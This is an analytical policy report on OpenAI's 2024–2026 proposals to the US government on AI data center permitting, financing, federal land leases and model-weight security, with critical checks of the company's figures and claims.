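# OpenAI's Proposals on Government Roles in Siting and Securing Frontier AI

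## What has OpenAI asked of government, and in which documents?

Since late 2024, OpenAI has published papers and letters on what the US government should do about AI data centers. It wants faster permits, public help with financing, access to federal land, and a federal partner in protecting its most advanced models from theft and misuse. It sent some of the documents to named officials and only posted others online. OpenAI was planning very large data centers throughout this period, so much of what it recommends as national policy would also lower its costs or shorten its waits.

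### Models, weights and power

The papers concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), usually known as the Economic Blueprint, uses the term for state-of-the-art large language models (systems that learn from text and produce it) that "lead on capability benchmarks".

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and the developer stores them as a file. Producing them takes enormous computing capacity, or compute, but the finished file can be copied onto a storage drive. The developer has no way to recall a stolen copy, and a thief with enough chips can run the model without paying for its training and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

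In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane (2025), listed the theft of model weights by China among the dangers American policy should guard against. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that developers left alone will not protect their weights enough, because a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its rivals. IFP would therefore make government help with energy and permits conditional on meeting security requirements. In its main papers of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI asks for faster permits in the United States but does not propose that condition.

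Training also explains why developers want such unusual sites. A training run spreads one job across many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers pack the chips close together and need the power in one place. Anthropic, a rival developer, similarly wrote in a 2025 report that frontier training means delivering large amounts of energy to specific data centers. OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny*, a September 2024 paper that Data Center Dynamics described as a pitch to the White House, estimated that a campus drawing 5 gigawatts (GW) would meet the projected needs of frontier models. One GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The campus would cost $100 billion and hold 2 million specialized chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site.

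The desire for scale follows from a rule of thumb in Lehane's March submission, which says that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this rule, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor, so if one step up takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times. The rule is loose, since intelligence has no agreed unit. Lehane also writes that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, and he expects lower prices to bring much more use.

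The sites planned so far are smaller than the 2024 estimate. Lehane (2025) reported in October that six sites were under way for Stargate, the privately financed data center program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. The six sites had a combined planned capacity of nearly 7 GW, an average of just over 1 GW each.

### Three places to put a data center

On a private site, such as Stargate's first campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer or its partners buy or lease the land, seek state and local permits, arrange the power and guard the buildings. Government acts mainly as a regulator and possibly as a source of credit.

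A company can also build a private campus on government land. In 2025 the Department of Energy asked, in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*, whether firms would develop, operate and maintain AI infrastructure on land it owns or manages. It hoped construction would begin by the end of that year and operation by the end of 2027. The government becomes the landlord and can write conditions into the lease, but the computers and the models on them stay in private hands. The August 2026 lease on a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio is an example of this arrangement.

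When the government runs the secure facility, the developer installs its model on the government's machines. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026) cited Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. He argued that national security work needs compute that is "available under government control". Unlike a lease of land, this arrangement gives the government custody of a working copy of the model. OpenAI's later idea of a "Classified Stargate" would combine private money with government accreditation.

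### Who is asking

Lehane signed the Economic Blueprint, both submissions to the White House science office and the letter to Congress, and he presented the first blueprint in Washington. He was first vice president of global affairs and later chief global affairs officer. In March 2025 he told Fox Business that the Trump administration had been "incredibly accessible" (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*).

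Lehane has been open about OpenAI's stake. In *Infrastructure is destiny in the AI era*, an opinion article published in The Hill during the 2024 presidential campaign, he wrote that OpenAI was seeking partners and private investors to fund campuses several times larger than the biggest existing US data centers. A year later, he put Stargate's planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years.

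The financing requests would also help some AI companies more than others. Lehane wrote in March 2025 that raising capital is hardest for newcomers competing with the hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can pay for much of their construction out of existing profits. A loan guarantee is worth most to firms that have to borrow, such as OpenAI.

More recently, OpenAI has formed a lobbying group with other investors in the same projects. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reported that the group's first job was to stop states from blocking AI data centers. These interests are a reason to check OpenAI's numbers, though they don't make its claims false, and one of the most prominent numbers turns out to be wrong.

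### The documents in order

Three earlier texts set out the themes: the September 2024 paper, Lehane's article, and OpenAI's (2024) comments to a Commerce Department agency, sent on November 4, 2024. The main series of documents follows.

- November 13, 2024: the Infrastructure Blueprint. OpenAI (2024) addressed it to no particular office, and Lehane expanded on it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as Data Center Dynamics reported. It contains five requests: AI economic zones with faster permits, a national program of transmission lines, government backstops for private investment, an AI compact with neighboring countries, and use of the Navy's experience with small reactors.
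- January 13, 2025: the Economic Blueprint, for US policymakers in general. OpenAI (2025) asked above all for nationwide rules in place of state-by-state ones, and added workforce proposals on February 20. In that February version of OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the company also asks for federal purchase commitments, because private markets alone "may not be enough" to pay for the infrastructure.
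- March 13, 2025: the submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield participating companies from some state laws, along with requests on export controls, copyright, infrastructure and federal use of AI.
- May 7, 2025: a letter to the Department of Energy. Park (2025), OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, set out what would make federal land attractive for data centers, including quick permits and cheap credit.
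- September 2025: OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which has no addressee and no signature. The company asks for loan guarantees to help AI firms buy US-made chips, and for use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets government move orders to the front of the queue, to obtain turbines and transformers.
- October 27, 2025: a second letter to OSTP, addressed to Michael Kratsios. Lehane's headline request is a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year.
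- May 26, 2026: the letter to congressional leaders of both parties. Lehane asks them to secure a standing supply of "strategic compute" for national security, and compares it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.
- November 5, 2026: the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint. OpenAI announced it in OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* together with a set of promises to host communities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the company wants industry rules that protect residents whoever builds nearby, and pledges to cover the full cost of electricity at future campuses that it owns and operates.

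Park also sent comments to a House working group on AI and energy, and Nextgov/FCW obtained them (*Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group*, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI published a broader paper on industrial policy. Salvaggio (2026) interprets that paper as marketing by a company facing stronger competition and preparing to go public (*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*).

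The emphasis of OpenAI's requests changed over the two years. Axios (2025) took the October 2025 letter as a sign that the industry, having slowed the push for federal AI regulation, now wanted federal help with construction. A year later, the difficulty was local opposition to data centers. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, discusses the newest blueprint in the context of midterm elections in which voters had turned against data centers.

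### China and the electricity gap

OpenAI makes the same argument in most of its papers up to October 2025. It says that leadership in AI depends on chips, data, energy and talent, and that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is building power supply much faster than the United States, so government should remove obstacles to construction and take on some of the financial risk. In the papers up to May 2025, OpenAI adds that investors hold a large pool of money that will go to China-backed projects if the US does not attract it.

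OpenAI pairs this warning with a promise of jobs. The September 2024 paper credits a working 5 GW campus in Texas with 48,279 jobs, but only 4,000 of them would be at the campus itself. The rest, estimated with an economic model, would be at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages.

The electricity comparison is the best-supported part of the case. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, by OpenAI's analysis of US government data. In the October 2025 letter, Lehane writes that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth while the US contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The percentage is muddled, because 51 GW is 12 percent of China's 429 GW. If it were 12 percent of global additions, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China did alone.

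The gap is still more than eightfold, but its significance for AI is less clear. Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and a gigawatt of solar panels yields far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power. OpenAI doesn't break down the 429 GW by source or estimate how much of it serves data centers. Data centers also wouldn't need most of the 100 GW a year that Lehane requests, which is meant to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of old plants as well. OpenAI's September 2024 paper cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that US data centers would require about 47 GW of extra capacity through 2030, though demand forecasts may have risen since.

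### The $175 billion

The claim about capital is much weaker. OpenAI first published it in September 2024, as an estimate of $175 billion "in global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed". Lehane called it an outside estimate calculated for OpenAI. A footnote to the September paper lists the sources, including the investment data firm Preqin, and the filters used to calculate the sum. The filters select several types of infrastructure funds in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. None of them selects for AI or data centers, so the money could as easily pay for a wind farm or a mobile phone network.

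By January 2025, OpenAI was describing the same sum as funds "awaiting investment in AI projects", but it offered no new calculation. In March it raised the sum to "hundreds of billions of dollars" without citing a source, and Park repeated that wording to the Department of Energy in May. At OpenAI's own figure of $100 billion per campus, the original sum would not have paid for two campuses.

OpenAI gives no evidence for its claim that the money had only two possible destinations. The Infrastructure Blueprint credits the phrase "no third option" to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had used it in a newspaper article about democratic and authoritarian AI. His argument was about political systems and included no data on where investors put their money. Infrastructure funds can also invest in Europe or India, or hold their cash. OpenAI itself proposed data centers in the Gulf in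 the same blueprint, and by May 2025 it was offering to help other countries build their own in return for investment in Stargate. A defender could answer that such projects count as US-backed wherever they are. But a fund could then choose American sponsors over Chinese ones without funding any site in the United States, which makes the claim a poor argument for changing American permit rules.

Later events have not supported the warning. RCR Wireless' *The AI infrastructure boom* added up the spending plans that four US companies announced early in 2025: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Alphabet and at least $60 billion at Meta. The total, $315 billion for a single year, is nearly twice the pool that OpenAI had feared losing. These were plans for worldwide spending from corporate budgets, so they do not show what the infrastructure funds did, but they do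 indicate that American AI projects were not short of capital when Lehane wrote to the White House that March. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that Stargate had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029.

OpenAI seems to have dropped the claim. Neither *Electrons Are Destiny* nor the October 2025 letter repeats the warning about funds flowing to China or explains where the $175 billion went. Both base their argument on the electricity gap.

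## How would AI economic zones work, and who would pay for the data centers?

OpenAI uses the term "AI economic zone" for an area where governments speed up permits, and possibly cut taxes, for AI data centers and the power plants that supply them. Each of OpenAI's descriptions of the idea is about a paragraph long, and the idea changed between November 2024 and March 2025.

The Infrastructure Blueprint of November 2024 proposed that state and federal governments create the zones together. States would receive incentives to speed up approval of solar arrays, wind farms and the reopening of unused nuclear reactors, though OpenAI did not specify them. A state that subsidized a project could demand a share of the new compute for its public universities. OpenAI's example was a center in Kansas for applying AI to farming.

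Four months later, Lehane (2025) proposed that local governments and industry also help create the zones. He also proposed relief from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects they approve. He modeled the zones' tax incentives on the first Trump administration's Opportunity Zones, mostly poor districts where investors can postpone tax on earlier capital gains and, if they keep their money there for ten years, owe no tax on its growth. Under the March submission, AI companies would still have to provide compute to universities, but as a separate requirement and no longer as a condition of state support.

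Lehane treated two kinds of NEPA relief as one when he asked for categorical exclusions, "such as a national security waiver". A categorical exclusion exempts a whole class of projects from detailed review because such projects normally do little environmental harm. A waiver would exempt a project because the country needs it urgently, whatever harm it does. The waiver is the bigger request, since a large gas-fired power plant would be unlikely to qualify for an exclusion. In his October 2025 letter, Lehane asked separately for exclusions where construction would have no significant impact and for faster or alternative reviews that take national security into account.

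Neither the October letter nor *Electrons Are Destiny* uses the term "AI economic zone" or repeats the request for university compute. By then, OpenAI was asking for changes to particular permits instead of zones.

### One campus, permit by permit

Suppose a developer plans a 1 GW data center on private land, with a gas-fired power plant beside it, emergency diesel generators, a gas pipeline that crosses a wetland, and a connection to the grid. The table lists the main approvals the project would need and what Lehane requested for each in October 2025.

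| Approval | Who decides | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and, in many states, a certificate for the power plant | City or county; state | None specific |
| Air permit for turbines and generators, under the Clean Air Act | Usually a state agency applying federal rules | A fast track for projects that matter to grid reliability; uniform rules for backup generators |
| Wetland permit and water-quality certification, under the Clean Water Act | Army Corps of Engineers; state | Shorter deadlines for certification; standard nationwide permits for pipelines and power lines |
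| NEPA review | The federal agency that grants a permit, pays for the project or owns the land | Exclusions and faster reviews on federal land or for projects with federal money |
| Grid connection | Utility or regional grid operator | Enforced deadlines; earlier connection for sites that can cut their power use |

NEPA applies to this campus only because the pipeline needs a federal wetland permit. If the developer reroutes the pipeline, there may be no federal decision to review, and a categorical exclusion would save no time. Even with an exclusion, the developer would still need other permits, such as an air permit for the turbines. NEPA relief helps much more on federal land, where the lease is a federal decision.

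The request on grid connections could matter more here. Lehane points to Texas's "Connect and Manage" practice, which lets a project connect before the grid operator finishes upgrading the lines. In return, the project must cut its power use when demand approaches the grid's limits. A data center can do this by pausing a training run, and OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it was already designing its systems to do so.

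A zone could also help with state permits, for example if the state surveyed the wetlands and settled the zoning for a whole area before any developer applied. OpenAI's descriptions don't discuss this. OpenAI asked for the least on zoning, and local opposition is now the company's main obstacle.

### Power lines and turbines

OpenAI's proposed National Transmission Highway Act would address the backlog of energy projects waiting to connect to the grid. The November 2024 blueprint cites estimates that the backlog included about 700 GW of solar power, 400 GW of storage and more than 200 GW of wind. The total of about 1,300 GW slightly exceeds all existing US generating capacity, although developers abandon many projects in such queues. The act would cover power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines, and would give the federal government new authority and funding for planning, permitting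 and paying, which OpenAI calls the three Ps.

Payment is the hardest of these to settle. Lehane notes that before anyone builds a line, the parties must agree on whose electricity bills will rise to cover it. OpenAI compares its proposed act with the 1956 law that created the interstate highways. Under that law, the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost, mostly from fuel taxes, but OpenAI does not specify an amount or a tax to fund its own act.

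In October 2025, Lehane turned to existing programs, including federal loans and grants for transmission. He also asked Congress to strengthen the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's power to approve some transmission lines over a state's objection. This is one of the few places where OpenAI asks for more federal authority over construction, and the change would reduce the states' authority.

OpenAI proposed using the priority purchases, or "rated orders", allowed under Title I of the Defense Production Act to obtain equipment. In March 2025, Lehane wanted rated orders for turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits) bound for data centers. By September, OpenAI had added backup generators, batteries, electrical steel and solar technology to its list.

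Rated orders change who gets equipment first without adding factories. If a data center receives a transformer a year early, another buyer, perhaps a utility replacing an old one, receives its transformer later. In the October letter, Lehane partly addresses this problem by proposing to use Title III of the same law, which lets the government fund new production. He expects direct funding to cut waits for critical grid equipment "from years to months".

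### What the White House took up

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended new NEPA exclusions for data centers, as Lehane had asked in March, and opening federal land to them, as Park had urged in May. It also recommended bringing more data center projects into a federal program that coordinates permits, considering a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for them, and using AI to speed up environmental reviews. It did not adopt the economic zones or the transmission act. Many companies had asked for faster permits, so the overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan.

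President Trump signed an executive order on data center permits the same day. The order also directed the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to provide financial support for large projects. That support could include loan guarantees, tax incentives and offtake agreements.

### Who finances Stargate

Stargate began as a private venture, although its founders announced it at the White House. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, said they would invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, published a year later, gives the goal as 10 GW by 2029. That implies $50 billion per gigawatt, two and a half times the cost in OpenAI's September 2024 paper.

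The division of labor now varies by site. Oracle works with the developer Vantage in Wisconsin and with Related Digital in Michigan. SB Energy is a partner in Milam County, Texas, and Microsoft builds some campuses for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site and OpenAI uses them.

OpenAI is therefore often a customer, and its partners raise much of the money based on its long-term commitment to pay them. Lenders face the risk that OpenAI's revenue will fall short. Oracle sold stock and bonds in November 2026 to raise money, and also arranged vendor financing, which is credit from its own suppliers. It then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

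Nvidia, which makes the chips, has gone further by agreeing in August to provide credit support for part of the Ohio campus. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) had described a possible guarantee in July. Nvidia, which profits from the construction, is thus taking on the kind of risk that OpenAI had wanted government to share.

Progress is harder to judge than the announcements suggest. In October 2025 Lehane saw "a clear path" to securing all 10 GW by the end of that year. In January 2026 OpenAI reported only that it was "well beyond halfway" in planned capacity, so it seems to have missed that date. It announced later in 2026 that it had passed the goal. Secured capacity may also not be running yet. The Abilene campus was being used to train and serve models by January 2026, but the New Mexico site was still under construction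 in September. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarizing an article in Data Center Knowledge, said the organizers had yet to prove they could turn the plan into infrastructure on that scale.

### The support OpenAI requested

OpenAI's requests for public money come in four forms, each with a different risk for taxpayers.

- Offtake commitments are promises to buy a project's output before anyone has built it. In November 2024 OpenAI proposed that government commit to buying energy, under the heading "Government backstops for high-value AI public works". In March 2025 Lehane supported commitments to buy compute. If demand disappoints, the government has paid for capacity it may not need.
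- Credit enhancement covers any measure that makes lenders more confident of repayment. Lehane listed tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" in March, and presented them as ideas the administration had already proposed.
- Loan guarantees would help AI companies buy chips made in the United States. OpenAI asked for these in September 2025. If the company defaults, the government repays the lender.
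- A wider manufacturing tax credit would cover AI servers and AI data centers as well as chip factories. Lehane asked for this in October 2025. The credit, which Congress had raised to 35 percent that summer, would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending. Unlike a guarantee, it costs the Treasury money even when the project succeeds.

### The backstop dispute

These requests drew little public attention until November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a government backstop, meaning a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. She said it would lower the interest rate and let a company borrow a larger share of the price. For example, if lenders would cover 80 percent of a $10 billion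 chip order with a guarantee, rather than 60 percent without one, the buyer would have to find only $2 billion instead of $4 billion.

Friar backtracked the same day in a LinkedIn post. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point that government and industry both had a part in building American industrial capacity.

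David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on November 6 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone was asking for a bailout, and that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. Sacks did not rule out the guarantee Friar had described, which would be agreed in advance rather than given to rescue a company already in trouble. The July executive order had expressly allowed for such guarantees.

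In a longer statement that day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the US. He did see a case for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, including a national reserve of computing power, perhaps financed with cheaper capital, provided that government received the benefit. He put OpenAI's own commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. That gap gave people reason to ask who would bear the losses if growth slowed.

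Altman's account is consistent with the October request, in which Lehane asks for grants, loans and guarantees for companies that make grid equipment, metals and semiconductor inputs. OpenAI would not be the borrower, but it would benefit from cheaper and earlier supplies.

The September paper is harder to reconcile with what Altman wrote. In it OpenAI supports guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips", and lists lower financing costs for those companies as a benefit. The borrower would be an AI company, possibly OpenAI itself. Altman could reply that the purpose was to help chip factories, which can raise money more easily when they are sure of having buyers. But chips are the largest single cost of an AI data center, so a guarantee on the chips would cover much of the data center's cost.

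In October, Lehane requested a tax credit for data centers themselves, so Altman's denial of wanting guarantees is literally true of that request. But in the March submission, Lehane endorsed "Government offtake and guarantees" as a way to bring capital into AI infrastructure, without restricting them to factories. Altman may have been describing OpenAI's private talks with officials, or its position that week, but his "one area" was too narrow a description of what the company had published.

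### Taxpayers, jobs and power bills

The dispute was over an old objection to loan guarantees, that the public bears the loss if a project fails while shareholders keep the profit if it succeeds. OpenAI answered in September that the United States had used similar support for shipbuilding, aerospace and energy. In October, Lehane added, citing an internal OpenAI analysis, that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic output over three years. Since $1 trillion is about 3 percent of a year's output, much of that gain could be the construction spending itself. The university compute would have given the public a direct share in the projects it supported, but OpenAI had stopped asking for it by the time it asked for chip guarantees.

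OpenAI now expects fewer permanent jobs per gigawatt than it did in 2024. Its 2024 paper gave a figure of 4,000 for a 5 GW campus, or 800 per gigawatt. For the roughly 8 GW Ohio campus, OpenAI (2026) expects 2,500, or just over 300 per gigawatt. Construction employs far more people, 35,000 in Ohio over six years, but those jobs are temporary. They also may not all be new, because Lehane estimated that OpenAI's plans would need about 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in some skilled trades. A town may gain more from property taxes than from the permanent jobs.

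The most damaging complaint about data centers is now that they raise electricity bills. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers, who are left paying if the project shrinks or never opens. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site. In Wisconsin, for example, its development partners are to pay for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. Ruddarraju (2026), OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, repeated the principle in an August letter to the governor of Texas.

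In November 2026, voters backed restrictions or rejected pro-development proposals in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Ballotpedia figures that Sataua cites. Two days after the election, OpenAI published its National Community Compact. The company said it was already working on the pledges before the vote, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*.

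The compact is more specific than the January promise. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay in full for electricity and grid upgrades, provide financial assurances that protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project, and use less power when the grid is under strain. OpenAI will also publish construction plans and noise projections before building starts, and will stop asking local officials for nondisclosure agreements, except for narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

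The financial assurances address the risk that projects are abandoned, which a promise to pay the bill would not. These measures don't fully protect households, because a very large new buyer can push up the market price of electricity even after paying for its own wires. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Sataua that residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

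The larger weakness is that the November promise to pay for power covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, as EconoTimes reported. It leaves out existing sites and, as worded, campuses that OpenAI only rents, such as the Ohio data center that SB Energy will build, own and operate and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. But OpenAI has made separate promises to the Ohio community, and its January pledge covered Stargate sites regardless of who owned them.

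In the policy blueprint released with the compact, OpenAI asks lawmakers to require data center developers to cover their electricity costs and limit their use of nondisclosure agreements. Such a law could close part of this gap, since it would bind Oracle and SB Energy as well as OpenAI. It would also make OpenAI's competitors pay costs that OpenAI has already promised to pay, although Google and Anthropic have made similar pledges on electricity.

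## On what terms will OpenAI build on federal land?

The federal government offered land for AI data centers on strict conditions, then dropped the conditions six months later. In Executive Order 14141, issued on January 14, 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, where companies could build data centers for frontier models and run them at full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies would compete for the sites, lease the land and own what they built.

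The official text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), lists duties that the departments were to write into the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed. A company would have to:

- follow government-chosen standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, covering model weights as well as buildings and equipment;
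- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for joint work on the risks of its models;
- report who was financing the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk;
- offer its models to the government for national security work at market rates or better;
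- pay fair market rent, along with the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual decommissioning;
- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

The security duty covered weights developed at the site as well as those stored there, so it arguably still applied to a model after the company copied it elsewhere. Biden left the choice of standards to the Commerce Department.

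### Sites without the conditions

The Trump administration kept the idea of using federal land. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 possible sites. The department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) described them as suited to rapid construction because they already had energy infrastructure. In its request for ideas from industry, the department said it expected to grant long-term ground leases or easements and might make developers bear all the costs. It advertised "secure locations" as an advantage of its land and asked companies whether physical security or cybersecurity would pose problems.

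The department had not yet invited bids when Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23. He replaced it with Executive Order 14318, the order that also allowed federal loan guarantees for data centers. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), gives no reason for the revocation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also ended the old order's security duties.

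Trump told the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites after consulting industry, and told the Environmental Protection Agency to help developers reuse contaminated industrial land. Agencies would also presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost did not trigger environmental review. The new order imposes no duties concerning model weights, model testing or government access to models, though it makes leases on military bases subject to security considerations. The departments can still negotiate security terms for any site, but the president no longer instructs them to.

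A day later, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named the first four locations: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Portsmouth site in Ohio, where OpenAI later became a tenant, was not among them, although the department was still evaluating other sites.

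### What OpenAI wanted from the land

OpenAI had answered the department's request on May 7, 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. In that letter, Park (2025) said a suitable site would have at least 300 buildable acres on stable ground, industrial-scale water, good access to highways, rail and ports, and a pool of skilled workers. OpenAI preferred communities that were enthusiastic about the project. It gave priority to sites that could supply power soon, either from the grid or from plants built alongside the data center.

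Park wanted leases that were predictable and easy to sign, deadlines for government reviews, and emergency exemptions from permit rules where warranted. The financial requests included low-interest loans, purchase guarantees, cost-sharing, favorable electricity rates and an immediate tax write-off for the full cost of equipment.

The most unusual request was for an "AI Supercomputer loan facility", which would pool money from several federal agencies and programs. A developer would sign one master credit agreement instead of negotiating collateral and payment schedules with each agency. The loans would be senior debt, which a borrower in trouble must repay before its other debts. That would limit the risk to taxpayers, though much of the collateral would probably be chips, which lose value as better ones appear. OpenAI (2025) left the loan facility and the site criteria out of the summary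 it posted online.

OpenAI made no commitments in return. Park wrote that the company would have to study any formal offer before deciding whether public land would "indeed expedite" its work. It would look especially for faster approval of large power plants and faster access to scarce equipment and grid connections.

The letter does not mention protecting model weights. Its site criteria mention security only where Park lists security and cybersecurity staff among the workers a region should have. This may be because the department had asked mostly about land and power and let companies skip questions, and because OpenAI had raised the theft of weights with the White House two months earlier. But if OpenAI had thought that guarded federal land would make its models safer, the letter was an obvious place to say so. The company seems to have wanted the land for speed and power.

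The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also argued in *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) that federal land could help relieve an energy shortage made worse by slow permits. It is unclear whether federal sites are better supplied with power than private ones. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants, and found that most had only moderate potential. The private Stargate site in Texas ranked among the best, as did two department sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus. Neither of those two was among the first four sites the department chose.

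### A tenant of a tenant

OpenAI gained access to federal land through a partner. On March 20, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, Ohio, to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds data centers and power plants. The plant enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001, first for nuclear weapons and later for power stations. Newsday (2026) noted that the site had been on the list of 16, but the department's March announcements don't mention a competition for the lease.

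In August OpenAI signed its 20-year lease with SB Energy, so it is SB Energy's tenant, not the government's. (Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives ten years, but OpenAI and Nvidia both announced 20.) To impose a condition on OpenAI, the Energy Department has to either put it in SB Energy's lease and have SB Energy pass it on, or make a separate agreement with OpenAI.

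OpenAI's first buildings may not stand on federal land. The campus combines land controlled by the Energy Department with private parcels nearby. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy's applications to fill streams and wetlands listed a little over 1,000 acres of private land for several data centers and power plants. SB Energy held options to buy that land and planned to start construction in October.

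Reports also differ on the size of the campus, mostly because some give its power supply and others its computing capacity. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of power generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. According to NVIDIA (2026), this will support 8 GW of computing equipment, since a data center also needs power for cooling and other overhead. OpenAI's share of about 8 GW is thus all of the planned computing capacity. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gives the power supply. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of computing and has an option on the other 3.75 GW. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028.

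### Who takes the financial risk

Nvidia's guarantee is worth up to $105 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Axios. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. If OpenAI leaves, SB Energy can look for another tenant or sell, and Nvidia covers any shortfall against a promised value. For example, if the promised value were $40 billion and the buildings sold for $25 billion, Nvidia would owe $15 billion. The headline's claim that Nvidia is not backing the rent seems too strong, because Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia would also support certain lease and power payments if OpenAI defaulted, which fits Axios' account of the filing.

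Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already holds a stake, and the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier helps finance demand for its own products. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during one day in July after reports that the guarantee could reach $250 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the criticism in August, writing that "OpenAI will pay the lease", though OpenAI can do so only as long as it has the money. OpenAI says it will pay from revenue and investors' capital, and only as each part of the site is ready. Until then, SB Energy and its backers pay for construction.

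None of the parties has announced a federal loan for the campus. For the gas plants, the Energy Department is counting on $33.3 billion in Japanese funding, rather than US taxpayers' money, that the US government secured in a trade deal.

### Who controls the machines

SB Energy will own and operate the data center, but the companies' announcements don't make clear who will own the chips. OpenAI plans to train frontier models there, so it could create the weights of some of its most valuable models in buildings that another company runs.

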